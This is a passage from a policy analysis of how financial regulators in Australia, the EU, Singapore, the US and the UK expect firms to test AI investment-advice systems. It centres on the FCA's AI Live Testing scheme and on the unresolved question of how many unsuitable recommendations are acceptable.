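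A regulator might require that a system advise no more than one in 1,000 clients who need their money within five years to put it in shares. Showing that would take about 3,000 independent cases without a failure, which is probably too many for a small advice firm to write and mark. Firms could share the cost of a common set of cases, but someone would have to keep most of them secret and replace them regularly, or systems would soon pass because they had learned the answers.

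## What existing rules require firms to test

Financial regulators in the UK, EU, US, Australia and Singapore all expect firms to test automated advice, but none has yet set a score that an AI system must reach. Most of their rules describe a process, such as writing a test plan before launch, and leave each firm to choose the number of cases and the failure rate it will accept. The rules also differ in which firms they cover. The most detailed guidance on testing models applies mainly to large banks, and the EU's AI Act doesn't treat investment advice as high-risk.

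### Rules written for robo-advisers

The most specific instructions about automated advice were written when software generated that advice from fixed rules, and Australia's are the most complete. ASIC's *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016), or Regulatory Guide 255, covers licensed firms whose algorithms advise retail clients without a human adviser directly involved. ASIC uses "must" for legal duties and "expect" for how it thinks firms should meet them. A firm that ignores an expectation doesn't automatically break the law, but ASIC is more likely to make inquiries.

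Nearly all the testing provisions in ASIC's guide are expectations. The firm should document the algorithm's purpose and design, including any decision trees, and keep a written test strategy with the plans, cases, results and fixes. It should carry out "robust testing" before the first client gets advice and regularly afterwards, update the algorithm when markets or the law change, and keep records of every change for seven years. ASIC doesn't specify what makes testing robust, how many cases a firm needs or how many may fail.

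ASIC also expects a qualified person to review a sample of the advice that clients received, more often at first and after any change. The reviewer should judge the quality of the advice instead of just completing a checklist. If the firm finds a fault that is likely to cost clients money, it should stop giving advice until it has repaired the fault, then find the affected clients and compensate them. It may also have to notify ASIC within 30 days.

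A few of the expectations in ASIC's guide are specific enough to turn into test cases. If a client gives inconsistent answers, the tool should point this out and let her correct them, have someone contact her, or turn her away. If the tool doesn't consider mortgages, it should ask whether she wants advice about repaying one, and turn her away if she says yes. ASIC also says it is more likely to scrutinise a tool that gives advice to everyone who uses it. The share of clients turned away is the closest the guide comes to a measure, but ASIC sets no target for it.

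What counts as a failure under the guide depends on the service the firm offers, so a tester needs to know the scope of that service before marking any answers. In one of ASIC's examples, an investor with A$7,500 uses a tool that only builds portfolios of exchange-traded funds. The tool explains at the start that it doesn't advise on repaying debt, gets her consent to this limit, and checks that her circumstances fit. ASIC considers the advice acceptable. A tool like that might pass without mentioning the example client's credit card, but an adviser who offered to look at all her finances would fail for the same omission. The tool would still have to turn the example client away because of the house.

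The guide also gives a financial reason to look for faults that affect many clients at once. An insurer may treat all the losses from one flawed algorithm as a single claim. If a firm's policy paid at most A$2 million per claim, and one fault cost 500 clients A$10,000 each, the firm would have to pay A$3 million of the A$5 million in losses itself.

The EU's approach is similar. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA)'s *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* explain how investment firms should apply the EU's suitability law, including to robo-advice. According to PlanetCompliance, a site about financial regulation, ESMA expects a robo-adviser to have a test strategy, policies for changing its algorithm, and regular reviews. ESMA is particularly concerned about clients who misjudge their own knowledge or appetite for risk, because a human adviser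 is more likely to notice contradictory answers. The current version dates from 2022 and replaced the earlier guidelines, as CMS Law-Now's *ESMA guidelines on suitability updated to take into account sustainability factors* (2022) explains.

ESMA defines robo-advice as a service that clients use directly. The pension provider's system, which drafts replies for an adviser to approve, would probably fall outside that definition. The adviser's recommendation would still have to be suitable, but the specific expectations about algorithms would not clearly apply to the software that drafted it. ASIC partly addresses this problem by telling firms that combine software with human advisers to consider its guide too.

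Singapore's 2018 Guidelines on Provision of Digital Advisory Services call for tests before launch and after changes, ways to resolve contradictory answers from clients, and checks on samples of advice. In the US, investment advisers must have written compliance policies and review them every year. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suggested in 2017 that robo-advisers' policies should cover testing and back-testing their code, and monitoring it after launch. Such staff guidance has no legal force of its own. Neither document sets a pass mark for these tests.

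### Where a language model does not fit

These expectations are reasonable for a program that follows fixed rules, because a firm can draw its decision tree, run every combination of answers, and store each version. Several of these expectations are hard to apply to a language model.

The most obvious difficulty is documentation. ASIC expects someone at each firm to understand the "rationale, risks and rules behind the algorithms", though not necessarily the computer code. A language model has no list of rules to understand. A firm can document its instructions to the model, its library and its checks, but these only describe what the firm wanted the system to do, which may differ from what it does. If the model only reads the client's message and ordinary software makes the decision, the firm can still document the rules that matter most.

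Reviewing a sample of advice is also much less effective when the advice comes from a language model. Suppose a programmer wrote "less than five years" instead of "five years or less", so a conventional program recommends shares to everyone who needs their money in exactly five years. A single such client in the sample reveals the mistake. But if a language model gives unsuitable advice to a random 1% of clients, a reviewer who reads 20 recommendations a month has only an 18% chance of seeing a bad one in a given month, and about a 91% chance over a year.

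ASIC expects a firm to stop giving advice after finding an error, which assumes that the firm can remove the error. A language model that handles 10,000 conversations a day and fails in 0.1% of them makes ten mistakes a day, and no repair will bring that number to zero. Read literally, ASIC's expectation would keep the system switched off permanently. A more workable reading is that the firm should stop when failures exceed a limit it set in advance, or when they fall on an identifiable group such as self-employed clients. How strict this is depends on the limit, which ASIC does not specify.

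The seven-year record is a practical problem for firms that rent a model, because they can't store a copy of it. They can keep the version's name, the settings, their own instructions, the retrieved documents and the advice. These records show what a client received and much of the model's input. But an investigator can't run the same model again after the supplier has retired it, and if the supplier changes the model without notice, the firm may not know there is a change to record.

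### Rules on models in general

Banks were following rules on model risk long before they used language models. In the UK, the main text is *SS1/23* (2023), a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. It has applied since 17 May 2024 and sets out five principles. One is independent validation, in which people who did not build a model test and challenge it. According to KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023), whoever approves a model should also make sure the firm acts on the validators' recommendations. Firms also need procedures for models that underperform, but they decide what counts as underperforming.

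The principles suit language models better than the robo-advice rules do. The PRA's definition of a model includes those with qualitative output, which could include a written recommendation. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA publishes policy statement PS6/23* (2023), firms should manage AI risks as part of model risk generally. Firms must make one or more named senior managers responsible for the whole framework.

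But few firms that give advice have to follow the principles. They apply only to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, though the PRA invites firms without that permission to use the principles voluntarily. The PRA excludes insurers, credit unions and the UK branches of overseas firms. If the woman's pension provider is an insurer, it doesn't have to follow the principles, and neither does a local advice firm. The PRA originally wanted a wider scope. According to Deloitte's *From Principle to Practice*, it planned to clarify later how the policy would apply to banks without approved internal models.

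American guidance is newer and less strict. The Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

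The guidance describes tests that would help an advice firm, including checks on data the developers did not use and on data from a later period, comparisons with other models, and monitoring for changes in clients or markets. A bank should also validate the models it buys, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. The guidance refers to performance thresholds, but each bank sets its own.

One of the main tests, outcomes analysis, compares what a model predicted with what happened. This works well for a lender, which can count how many borrowers with a predicted default rate of 2% defaulted. An advice firm can't check its recommendations this way, because a gain in the market doesn't make an unsuitable recommendation suitable. It would have to compare the system's recommendations with those of competent advisers, which measures agreement instead of results.

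The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. Its definition of a model leaves out simple rule-based software with no statistical or financial theory behind it. A basic questionnaire and a chatbot could therefore both fall outside the guidance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece, criticized the guidance for leaving bankers to work out the hardest questions about AI themselves.

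One of the agencies partly filled the gap in November. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework (OCC, 2026) to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence", following an executive order from October. The framework suggests ranking systems by the harm a failure could do. A simple rule-based agent that can start a payment may deserve stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

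Testing is one of the 16 components of the OCC's AI supervisory framework, but the framework creates no new requirements. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) says banks should consider testing their controls and keeping enough records to reconstruct an AI agent's important actions. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that most of the framework's wording concerns what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

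### Rules on AI

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists two high-risk uses in financial services: judging people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risks and setting prices in life and health insurance. Investment advice isn't on the list, so the chatbot that tells the example client to put her house deposit into shares isn't high-risk, although the system that decides whether she may have a credit card is. The Act mainly requires a chatbot's developer to make sure that people know they are talking to a machine.

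The Act comes closer to setting a pass mark for high-risk systems than any of the guidance for robo-advisers does. Article 9 requires the developer to test the system before launch against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. A lender that builds its own credit model might allow it to wrongly rate up to 5% of reliable borrowers as risky. Developers set their own thresholds, so another lender could lawfully choose 15%. Article 15 requires the developer to state the system's accuracy, and how that was measured, in the instructions for use. A bank that buys a finished system has lighter duties, mainly to follow the instructions and monitor the system's performance.

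These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. The delay makes little difference to investment advice, because in the EU a firm's duty to test an AI adviser comes mainly from the suitability rules and ESMA's guidelines.

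By contrast, the final guidelines on AI risk that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued on 7 October 2026 apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). Firms have until October 2027 to set up oversight, an inventory of their AI systems and a way of assessing risk. Expectations for testing and monitoring take effect a year later, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026).

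How much a firm has to do depends on how much harm a system could cause. Basic policies are enough for AI that proofreads emails, while credit decisions and other uses with a large effect on customers need stricter controls. The announcement of the draft, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), listed three things to consider: the system's impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. A drafting tool and a chatbot built on the same model could give the example client the same bad recommendation, but the chatbot would need more testing because no adviser reads its answer first.

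The guidelines hold firms responsible for AI they buy. If a firm can't reduce the risk of a supplier's model to a level it accepts, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. This is demanding for a firm whose advice depends on one supplier, because a replacement would have to go through all the tests again.

MAS was more specific about methods in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), which reports what it observed at major banks and includes a section on generative AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Adopted MAS artificial intelligence model risk management observations for financial institutions*, the paper links robustness to sensitivity analysis (changing an input and measuring how far the output moves), stress tests and separate results for different groups of customers. It also covers simulated attacks, performance thresholds and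 checks for drift. These cover most of the kinds of test that an advice system needs, but MAS published them as observations of what banks do, so they don't bind anyone, and the banks chose the thresholds.

### How the UK's general duties imply testing

The UK has no equivalent of Singapore's guidelines. An advice firm's duty to test its AI system instead comes from rules that barely mention software, and the firm needs a different kind of evidence for each rule.

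Under the suitability rules, which focus on the individual client, a firm remains fully responsible for suitability when software carries out part of the assessment. The tools it uses to profile clients must be fit for purpose, and it must identify and reduce their limitations. The UK inherited this wording from EU law. A firm can hardly identify a language model's limitations without testing it, so the rule implies at least the tests of missing facts, contradictory answers and changes in circumstances. The rule applies more clearly to tools that collect and interpret the client's answers than to a model that only writes the letter.

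These rules require every recommendation to be suitable, however well the system performs on average, so they are stricter than any threshold. But a firm can't use them to decide when a system is ready to launch, because no firm can promise to make no mistakes.

The Consumer Duty applies to a firm's customers as a whole. Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, monitor customers' results, and check whether any group does worse than others. They must also test important communications where appropriate. Suppose the pension provider shows 100 customers an accurate answer about pension withdrawals, and 30 of them wrongly think they can take the money out at 50. The answer has failed under the Duty, even though it would have passed an accuracy test.

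Foreseeability is probably the main reason firms need to test. Published experiments have shown that language models can overreact to a careless answer about risk, or give way to a user who insists. A firm that launches an advice system without checking for these faults would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen them. The Duty is less clear about faults that nobody has described yet, and about how much a firm must spend looking for them.

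Senior managers need records of testing because they are personally accountable. The FCA can act against a senior manager if the firm broke a rule in the area they manage and they did not take the steps that a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take. The test plan, the results for each group of clients and the reasons for accepting the remaining failures are much stronger evidence of such steps than the supplier's benchmark score, which is little evidence on its own.

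Even a careful manager can't be sure of having done enough, because a system that passes every one of a few hundred test cases could still fail many times in use. No rule specifies whether approving the system on that evidence would be reasonable. The manager might find out only if the system fails and the FCA investigates. This gives cautious managers a reason to reject systems that would help clients.

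### Whether principles are enough

In a January 2026 report on AI in financial services, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, said that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were exposing the public to potentially serious harm by taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need before using it. It also called for AI-specific stress tests.

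The regulators replied that firms already have to follow rules that cover AI. The FCA doesn't plan to write new ones, and its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, has argued that the technology changes every few months, too fast for detailed rules. Breeden replied for the Bank in an April letter that AI did not yet threaten the whole financial system. The FCA has since published examples of good and poor practice, which give the committee part of what it wanted without creating new requirements.

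The history of the more detailed rules supports the regulators to some extent. ASIC's reference to decision trees made sense in 2016 but is of little use for a language model. When the American agencies updated their guidance in 2026, they had to exclude the systems that banks most needed help with. The duty to give suitable advice has needed no change, and a firm can't escape it by arguing that its chatbot isn't a "model". MAS reported strong support for a principles-based approach when it consulted on Singapore's AI guidelines, though firms subject to the rules have an obvious interest in flexible ones.

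The committee's side has the better argument about what happens before a client is harmed. Principles work well for establishing afterwards that a firm was at fault, but they don't require firms to run comparable tests. One firm could approve a system after testing it on 50 invented cases, another could approve the same system after 5,000 realistic ones, and both could sincerely believe they had met the Consumer Duty. The FCA would struggle to rank the two firms' testing, and small firms without statisticians would struggle most to decide which tests to run.

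Detailed rules about evidence would probably last longer than detailed rules about technology. A regulator could require every firm to record how many independent cases it ran, who marked them, how many failed in each group of clients, which version it tested and what limit it had set beforehand. The same record would suit a decision tree or a language model. ASIC's expectation of a written test strategy, which covers some of it, is still useful ten years later. A firm could still choose easy cases or a generous limit, but the FCA could see that it had. The cost would fall most heavily on small firms, which is a reason to ask less of a tool that drafts letters than of a chatbot that advises clients directly.

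Among the duties below, only the AI Act legally requires a firm to set numerical thresholds in advance, and it doesn't cover investment advice.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What they should test | Method, measure or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, ASIC's guide 255 | Licensed firms giving automated advice to retail clients | The algorithm before launch and regularly afterwards, and samples of advice | Written test strategy and human review; no measure or threshold |
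| EU, ESMA's suitability guidelines | Investment firms, including robo-advisers | The algorithm, regularly and when it changes | Test strategy; no threshold |
| Singapore, digital advisory guidelines | Firms offering automated advice | The tool before launch and after changes, and samples of advice | Sample checks; no threshold |
| US, SEC staff guidance | Robo-advisers, without legal force | The code, and its performance after launch | Testing and back-testing; no threshold |
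| UK, PRA's model risk principles | Banks and large investment firms with approved capital models | Each model, in proportion to its risk | Independent validation; the firm sets its own limits |
| US, Federal Reserve's model risk guidance | Mainly banks with over $30 billion, not enforceable; excludes generative AI and agents | Models before use and as conditions change | Several methods; the bank sets its own thresholds |
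| US, OCC's examiner framework | Examiners of national banks; no new duties for the banks | Generative AI and agents, according to the harm they could do | Suggestions only; creates no required threshold |
| EU, AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Mainly developers of high-risk systems, including credit scoring but not investment advice | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The developer must set metrics and thresholds before testing |
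| Singapore, MAS's AI risk guidelines | All financial institutions, with testing in the second phase from October 2028 | AI systems, in proportion to their risk | Proportionate controls; no common threshold |
| UK, suitability rules | Firms giving regulated advice | Whether tools are fit for purpose and what their limitations are | None named; each recommendation must be suitable |
| UK, Consumer Duty | Firms serving retail customers | Important communications, and results for different groups | Monitoring of outcomes; no threshold |
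| UK, senior managers' accountability | Named individuals at authorised firms | Whatever reasonable steps require | None named |

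## The FCA's live tests and why the question stays open

Existing rules let each firm choose its own tests and limits, so the FCA has to judge whether a firm chose well. In April 2025 it published questions about how to make that judgment for advanced AI, and proposed to work on them with firms that were ready to launch a system.

### The questions of April 2025

The FCA asked "how to assess if an AI model is sufficiently robust", including which metrics to use and how firms should monitor robustness. It also asked what it would mean for a model's use in UK financial markets if the output was not robust enough or nobody could explain it. The other questions were about checks on inputs and outputs, how to measure bias and how much of it to remove, the effect on different groups of consumers, and what firms do when a model produces bad results.

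An answer to one of these questions is of little use without the others. Suppose the pension provider's system gives unsuitable advice to 2% of clients who write in broken English. The provider will notice only if it measures results for that group. It then needs a standard for judging whether 2% is too high. If it is, the provider must also know whether it has to withdraw the system or can keep using it for other clients.

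The FCA said these questions were hard to answer in a way that is "measurable, evidenced, and meaningful". It said AI was changing quickly and nobody had all the answers, so it wanted to develop a shared technical understanding with firms. It had also promised the Prime Minister in January 2025 to rely on existing frameworks instead of writing rules for AI. A numerical pass mark would look very much like such a rule, so the FCA had a reason not to set one even if it had known which number to choose.

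Its worked example is a lender that uses a predictive model to decide on loans and estimate how much to set aside for bad ones. The suggested measures include approval rates, interest rates and loan terms for different groups and regions, lending to small businesses, and default rates in good and bad economic times. The lender would also document how it reached individual decisions and how confident it was in them.

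Most of these measures track results rather than robustness. A lender could approve 60% of applicants in every region even if many of its decisions would change when an applicant rounded her income to the nearest thousand. Default rates in good and bad times come closer to measuring robustness, because they compare results under different conditions. But the FCA expected each group of firms to test for about six months, and six months will rarely include both a boom and a recession. The lender could add historical data, as the FCA suggests, though the next recession may differ from past ones.

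The lending example also suggests what firms should do when a model isn't robust enough. The FCA mentions limiting the number of loans during the test, adding human checks and having a clear procedure for stopping the model. An advice firm could similarly restrict its system to clients with no debts who don't need their money for ten years. The FCA does not say how fragile a model can be before such limits are no longer enough.

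### How AI Live Testing works

AI Live Testing is voluntary, and firms compete for places. It is open to firms that provide or support financial services in the UK, including suppliers of AI models. Under the criteria proposed in April 2025, an applicant needs a working prototype, evidence that it has tested the system effectively, and plans to launch the system and monitor it afterwards. Firms with less developed ideas can use the FCA's sandboxes, which offer data and computing power.

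The scheme is meant to help firms whose prototypes work but never reach customers, a problem the FCA calls "POC paralysis", after "proof of concept". Firms go through three phases: discovery, framework validation and AI system testing. For the pension provider, discovery would presumably establish what its system does and whom it could harm. Framework validation would check whether the provider's planned measures fit those risks, and system testing would apply them. The last phase includes an evaluation that the firm and the regulator share. FCA staff advise on the rules, and Advai, a London company specialising in automated AI tests, provides technical support.

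The first group of firms started in October 2025. The FCA listed its members as Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl, and their uses of AI included financial advice and debt resolution. The second group started in April 2026 and consists of Aereve, Coadjute, Barclays, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (Scottish Widows), UBS and Palindrome (FCA, 2026). Their uses include targeted support for investments, explanations of credit scores, payments by AI agents and checks for money laundering. The FCA did not say which firm was testing which use. Scottish Widows is in both groups, so the two groups include 14 firms.

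From the start, the FCA excluded auditing and certification from its live tests, so a bank that takes part can't advertise its chatbot as FCA-approved. However, the FCA can give participants what it calls regulatory comfort, such as individual guidance on how a rule applies to them or a waiver of a requirement.

The FCA first planned to publish an evaluation in spring 2026 but now expects to publish it in the first quarter of 2027, after the second group finishes. In 2025 it proposed measuring success by the number of firms that applied and completed tests, the types of model, their uses, any effect on markets, and evidence of good outcomes for consumers. The evaluation could cover all of these without explaining how an advice firm can measure robustness. For example, its evidence of good outcomes might be customer satisfaction, which is a poor measure of whether advice is suitable.

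### What firms told the FCA

In September 2025, the FCA published a summary of the 67 responses to its proposal and said the summary did not set out the FCA's own views or policy. Most of the responses came from organisations it doesn't regulate.

Almost all respondents said that AI systems can produce different results from identical inputs, and that it was hard to decide how much testing a system needed. They thought the right measures depended heavily on the use. Many found it unclear how financial rules apply to the design, validation and monitoring of a model, especially for credit decisions, financial advice and fraud detection, where a small deviation can do disproportionate harm. A few said the vague duty on senior managers to take "reasonable steps" delays approval, because managers fear personal consequences.

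Respondents also complained about the cost of tests, the difficulty of making them repeatable, and old computer systems that do not connect easily to AI. Some said that because suppliers disclose so little, firms tend to rely only on models they have built themselves. That can't be true of the whole sector, since outside suppliers provided 39% of the systems in the Bank of England's 2026 survey. It may be true of firms that are cautious about advice and other sensitive uses.

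Many respondents wanted industry standards, but most of them suggested working groups and training forums without saying what the standards should contain. Some made a more concrete proposal for a shared benchmark of anonymised results. Respondents also repeatedly asked the FCA to publish case studies from the tests, and one wrote that "firms are often more convinced by peer examples than theoretical advice". Others wanted firms to send anonymised performance data to a central store of AI incidents.

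Larger firms seemed less worried about the lack of guidance. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports on three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, at which most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. This may be because big banks employ specialists who can interpret broad principles, while many of the FCA's respondents were start-ups and consultancies. But several participants said that traditional model validation, which relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable for generative AI. They wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring the results of whole systems.

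### What the FCA has said since

On 19 October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, its fullest response so far. It had promised them in March after the Treasury Committee's report. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, they include 20 short case studies and draw on the FCA's supervision of firms, a survey and the live tests. The FCA plans to update them as practice develops.

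In one case study, a firm used AI to improve its replies to complaints and first tried the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. The firm was right to check, but the test showed only that the replies were clearer, and a clear reply can still wrongly reject a complaint. Other firms had no formal process for testing and approving AI, or accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them, according to National Law Review. One firm had to redesign its product because the supplier retired the model it was built on. Lewis Silkin reports that the FCA also criticised firms for exaggerating the accuracy of their systems, and for relying too heavily on language models to spot vulnerable customers without testing the models properly.

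The FCA advises firms to track live results so that they can deal with problems quickly, and to consider starting with low-risk pilots. Mondaq reports that the FCA also recommended negotiating contracts that require suppliers to give notice of model updates. With such a contract, the pension provider could rerun its tests before an update reached clients.

The examples make it easier for the FCA to criticise a firm that ran no tests, but they don't help much with a firm that ran many. Suppose the provider tests its system on every group of clients, monitors the results, and finds that 3% of self-employed clients get unsuitable advice. It has followed the good practice but still doesn't know whether it may continue using the system.

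On the same day, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). According to The Paypers, firms would have to report significant AI failures and near misses under the existing rules on incidents, and AI agents would need "continuous, conditional assurance". A conditional approval would presumably last only as long as a system met the conditions. For example, the pension provider might let an agent move up to £5,000 between a client's savings accounts as long as the agent passed a daily set of test cases and the supplier hadn't changed the model. If either condition failed, an adviser would have to approve each transfer. This is better than a single decision at launch because it takes account of drift, though someone still has to choose the £5,000 limit and the daily pass mark.

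Rusu has also argued that anyone who builds a model must consider who will use it and what the effect will be. The Asian Banker's *UK's FCA sharpens AI oversight as banks deploy models at scale* reports that the FCA expects tests to measure real effects on consumers as well as technical performance. A firm would therefore have to find out what clients did after reading the advice, which takes longer and costs more than scoring a set of finance questions.

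In July, Mills had concluded that the regulatory framework was sound, but that outcome testing becomes harder when models change quickly and decisions depend on several suppliers. Firms told the review they needed clearer guidance on how to provide evidence of good outcomes from services that keep changing. International financial standard-setters are not yet trying to write comprehensive standards, so firms often look to voluntary ones from bodies such as NIST and ISO. Mills recommended expanding the FCA's AI Lab, which runs the live tests, so it can better evaluate models and systems. The FCA says it is implementing six of the review's seven recommendations.

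The FCA's latest statements are about agents. *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, published by The Paypers on 25 November, reports that firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, its risks, and the controls needed in real time and under stress. O'Hanlon (2026) reported on 30 November in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA wanted clear limits on agents to protect consumers. Neither statement sets a measure of robustness, although a limit on an agent's spending is easy to test.

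### What more data could settle

Part of the question is open because nobody has collected the evidence, for example on which tests best predict how a system will behave with real clients. Goel (2026), in *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services*, summarised a workshop that the Alan Turing Institute organised with the FCA in April, attended by more than 30 people from banks, regulators and other institutions. In a poll, participants chose failures that become visible only in live, connected systems as the most underestimated risk. They thought stress tests and simulated attacks revealed more than benchmarks about how agents would behave after launch. They expected firms, regulators and academics to disagree most over what counts as sufficient evidence. These are the opinions of a small group, but most of its members worked directly on deploying or governing AI.

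Live tests could replace some of these opinions with measurements. For example, a study could run the same rewording test on 30 advice systems before launch, and advisers could then review a random sample of each system's live recommendations for six months. If the systems that did worst in the test also gave the most unsuitable advice, firms would have a good reason to use it. If there was no relationship, they could stop paying for it.

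The current scheme is too small for that comparison because its 15 places are spread over uses as different as investment support and money-laundering checks. Its size also makes it harder to publish the benchmark that respondents wanted. If only two or three firms are testing targeted support, their competitors could probably guess which results belonged to which firm, even without names.

Reports of near misses could provide more data, but a firm that reviews 1,000 recommendations a month can find more near misses than one that reviews 50, even if its system is safer. The FCA would therefore need to know how many recommendations each firm checked, as well as how many problems it reported.

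More data could also help decide whether humans or AI should mark the answers. Some workshop participants doubted that human judgement was a gold standard, since experts often agree only after receiving detailed instructions and lists of unusual cases. They suggested that an AI grader given the same instructions might be easier to audit. Panellists were more cautious, and thought AI graders were better suited to marking tasks such as summaries than to judging an agent's decisions. Researchers could settle much of this by checking both kinds of grader against carefully reviewed cases.

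### Choices about acceptable harm

The FCA can't calculate how much bad advice is acceptable, however much data it collects. Suppose the pension provider could offer its system to 100,000 people who would otherwise get no advice. Extensive tests show that 97,000 would get suitable recommendations and 3,000 would not, including 300 who would lose money they couldn't afford to lose. More tests could make these estimates more precise, but they couldn't determine whether helping the 97,000 justifies harming the 300.

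The FCA's objectives conflict here, because it has to secure an appropriate degree of protection for consumers but also has a secondary objective to support growth and the UK's international competitiveness. Mills expects it to weigh its appetite for the opportunities of AI against the risks to consumers and markets. According to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026), the review also said the FCA would have to set its tolerances and thresholds so that closer monitoring did not discourage innovation or reasonable risk-taking.

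Firms have the same difficulty internally. Some workshop participants said they had plenty of metrics but didn't know what to do with them, when they had tested enough, or who should decide. People who validate models tend to be cautious because they get the blame if something goes wrong. The panel concluded that the amount of testing should depend on the worst that could happen, since in some uses "even 5% errors can be huge".

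The FCA hopes to establish a consensus through its work with firms. Firms know their systems best, but they also profit from them, and a consensus among firms would leave out the clients who bear the losses. Some respondents in 2025 suggested involving consumers in the tests. Their involvement would help especially when choosing the tolerance, because a client may care more than a bank does about the difference between losing £500 and losing a house deposit.

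The FCA hasn't set a limit on mistakes, so each firm's risk committee chooses its own, and clients can't tell which committees were strict. This seems the strongest reason to think the live tests alone won't settle the question. Even if the FCA learned everything about the 15 systems, it would still have to decide how many mistakes to allow.

### Tests that go out of date

Rathi has given the speed of change as a reason not to write detailed rules, but it also makes test results go out of date. In June, Breeden noted in *Agents of change* that the length of software task leading models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. At the faster rate, it would grow eightfold in a year. The FCA's evaluation will come out about a year after its second group began testing, so suppliers may already have replaced the models in the systems it describes.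 The ability to complete longer software tasks does not necessarily mean better advice, but it suggests that agents will soon be able to do things nobody tested in April.

The kinds of system also change. The workshop's panel regarded chatbots and systems that retrieve documents as "yesterday's news" and expected firms to concentrate on agents. A tester can send a chatbot many messages and check each reply, but an agent may take 20 steps with several tools. If it has only three options at each step, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences, so the panel considered it impractical to test agents by brute force for every use.

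All this is a good reason not to write a fixed set of test cases into a rulebook, but the FCA could still set a measure, such as the share of clients who get unsuitable advice, and let firms change how they collect the evidence. The tests also have to be fast. The panel warned that if testing is too slow, staff may bypass the people responsible for model risk. A quick test of the most serious failures may therefore protect clients better than a thorough one finished after launch.

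### Who joins, and who judges

Voluntary tests favour firms that are already well prepared. To get a place, a firm has to show that it has tested its system effectively, which excludes the firms most likely to harm clients. Suppose 10% of advice systems across the market have a serious fault, but only 2% of those from eligible firms do. Then 15 systems from eligible firms would include at least one faulty system about 26% of the time, compared with 79% for 15 picked at random from the whole market. If the FCA finds no serious faults in its live tests, that will therefore be weak evidence that the market is safe.

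The FCA could reply that it wants to learn how to test systems, and that careful firms have more to teach it. That is reasonable for developing methods, but a method that works for a bank with a large data science team may be useless to a firm with six advisers and a chatbot bought from a supplier. To find out how small firms manage, the FCA would have to use its ordinary supervision or pay for some of them to take part.

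Helping a firm also makes it harder for the FCA to judge that firm later. If FCA staff discuss the firm's choice of metrics and the system later harms clients, the firm can argue that the regulator saw the plan and raised no objection. The problem is greater if the FCA gave the firm individual guidance in writing. Under the FCA's Handbook, a firm that follows such guidance in the circumstances it was meant for can normally expect the FCA to treat it as having complied with the rule the guidance covers. Clients could still complain to the ombudsman, but the FCA would have limited its own power to act.

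Respondents wanted the live tests to be separate from supervision, and a few firms wanted a safe harbour for those that disclose failures. Firms would probably be more honest if a disclosure couldn't lead to a fine. But if the tests were completely separate, supervisors would not hear about a fault that other firms might share. The FCA says it values the tests partly because they show it the risks firms face in practice.

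Its technical partner, Advai, has interests too, because it sells AI testing and would gain if regulators expected more testing. Advai also responded to the 2025 proposal, as did NatWest and Palindrome, which both later got places in the tests. Answering a public consultation is not improper, and interested firms are the most likely to apply.

These conflicts seem manageable. Regulators have long given guidance to firms they supervise, and staff who have seen 15 test plans should be better at judging the next one. The FCA could reduce the risk by having different staff investigate participants, and by publishing the measures and limits that firms used, anonymously where possible. Outsiders could then check whether the FCA had accepted low standards from the firms it helped.

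### Test schemes elsewhere

In April 2025, the FCA said it did not believe anyone else offered a service like AI Live Testing, which is for systems about to reach real customers. The closest comparison is probably Hong Kong, where the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the banking regulator, opened a sandbox for generative AI in 2024 with Cyberport, a government-owned technology park. Banks get computing power, technical help and feedback from supervisors while they test systems in a controlled setting. That is closer to the FCA's sandboxes than to AI Live Testing. A controlled setting protects clients better, but it can't show how clients behave when their own money is at stake.

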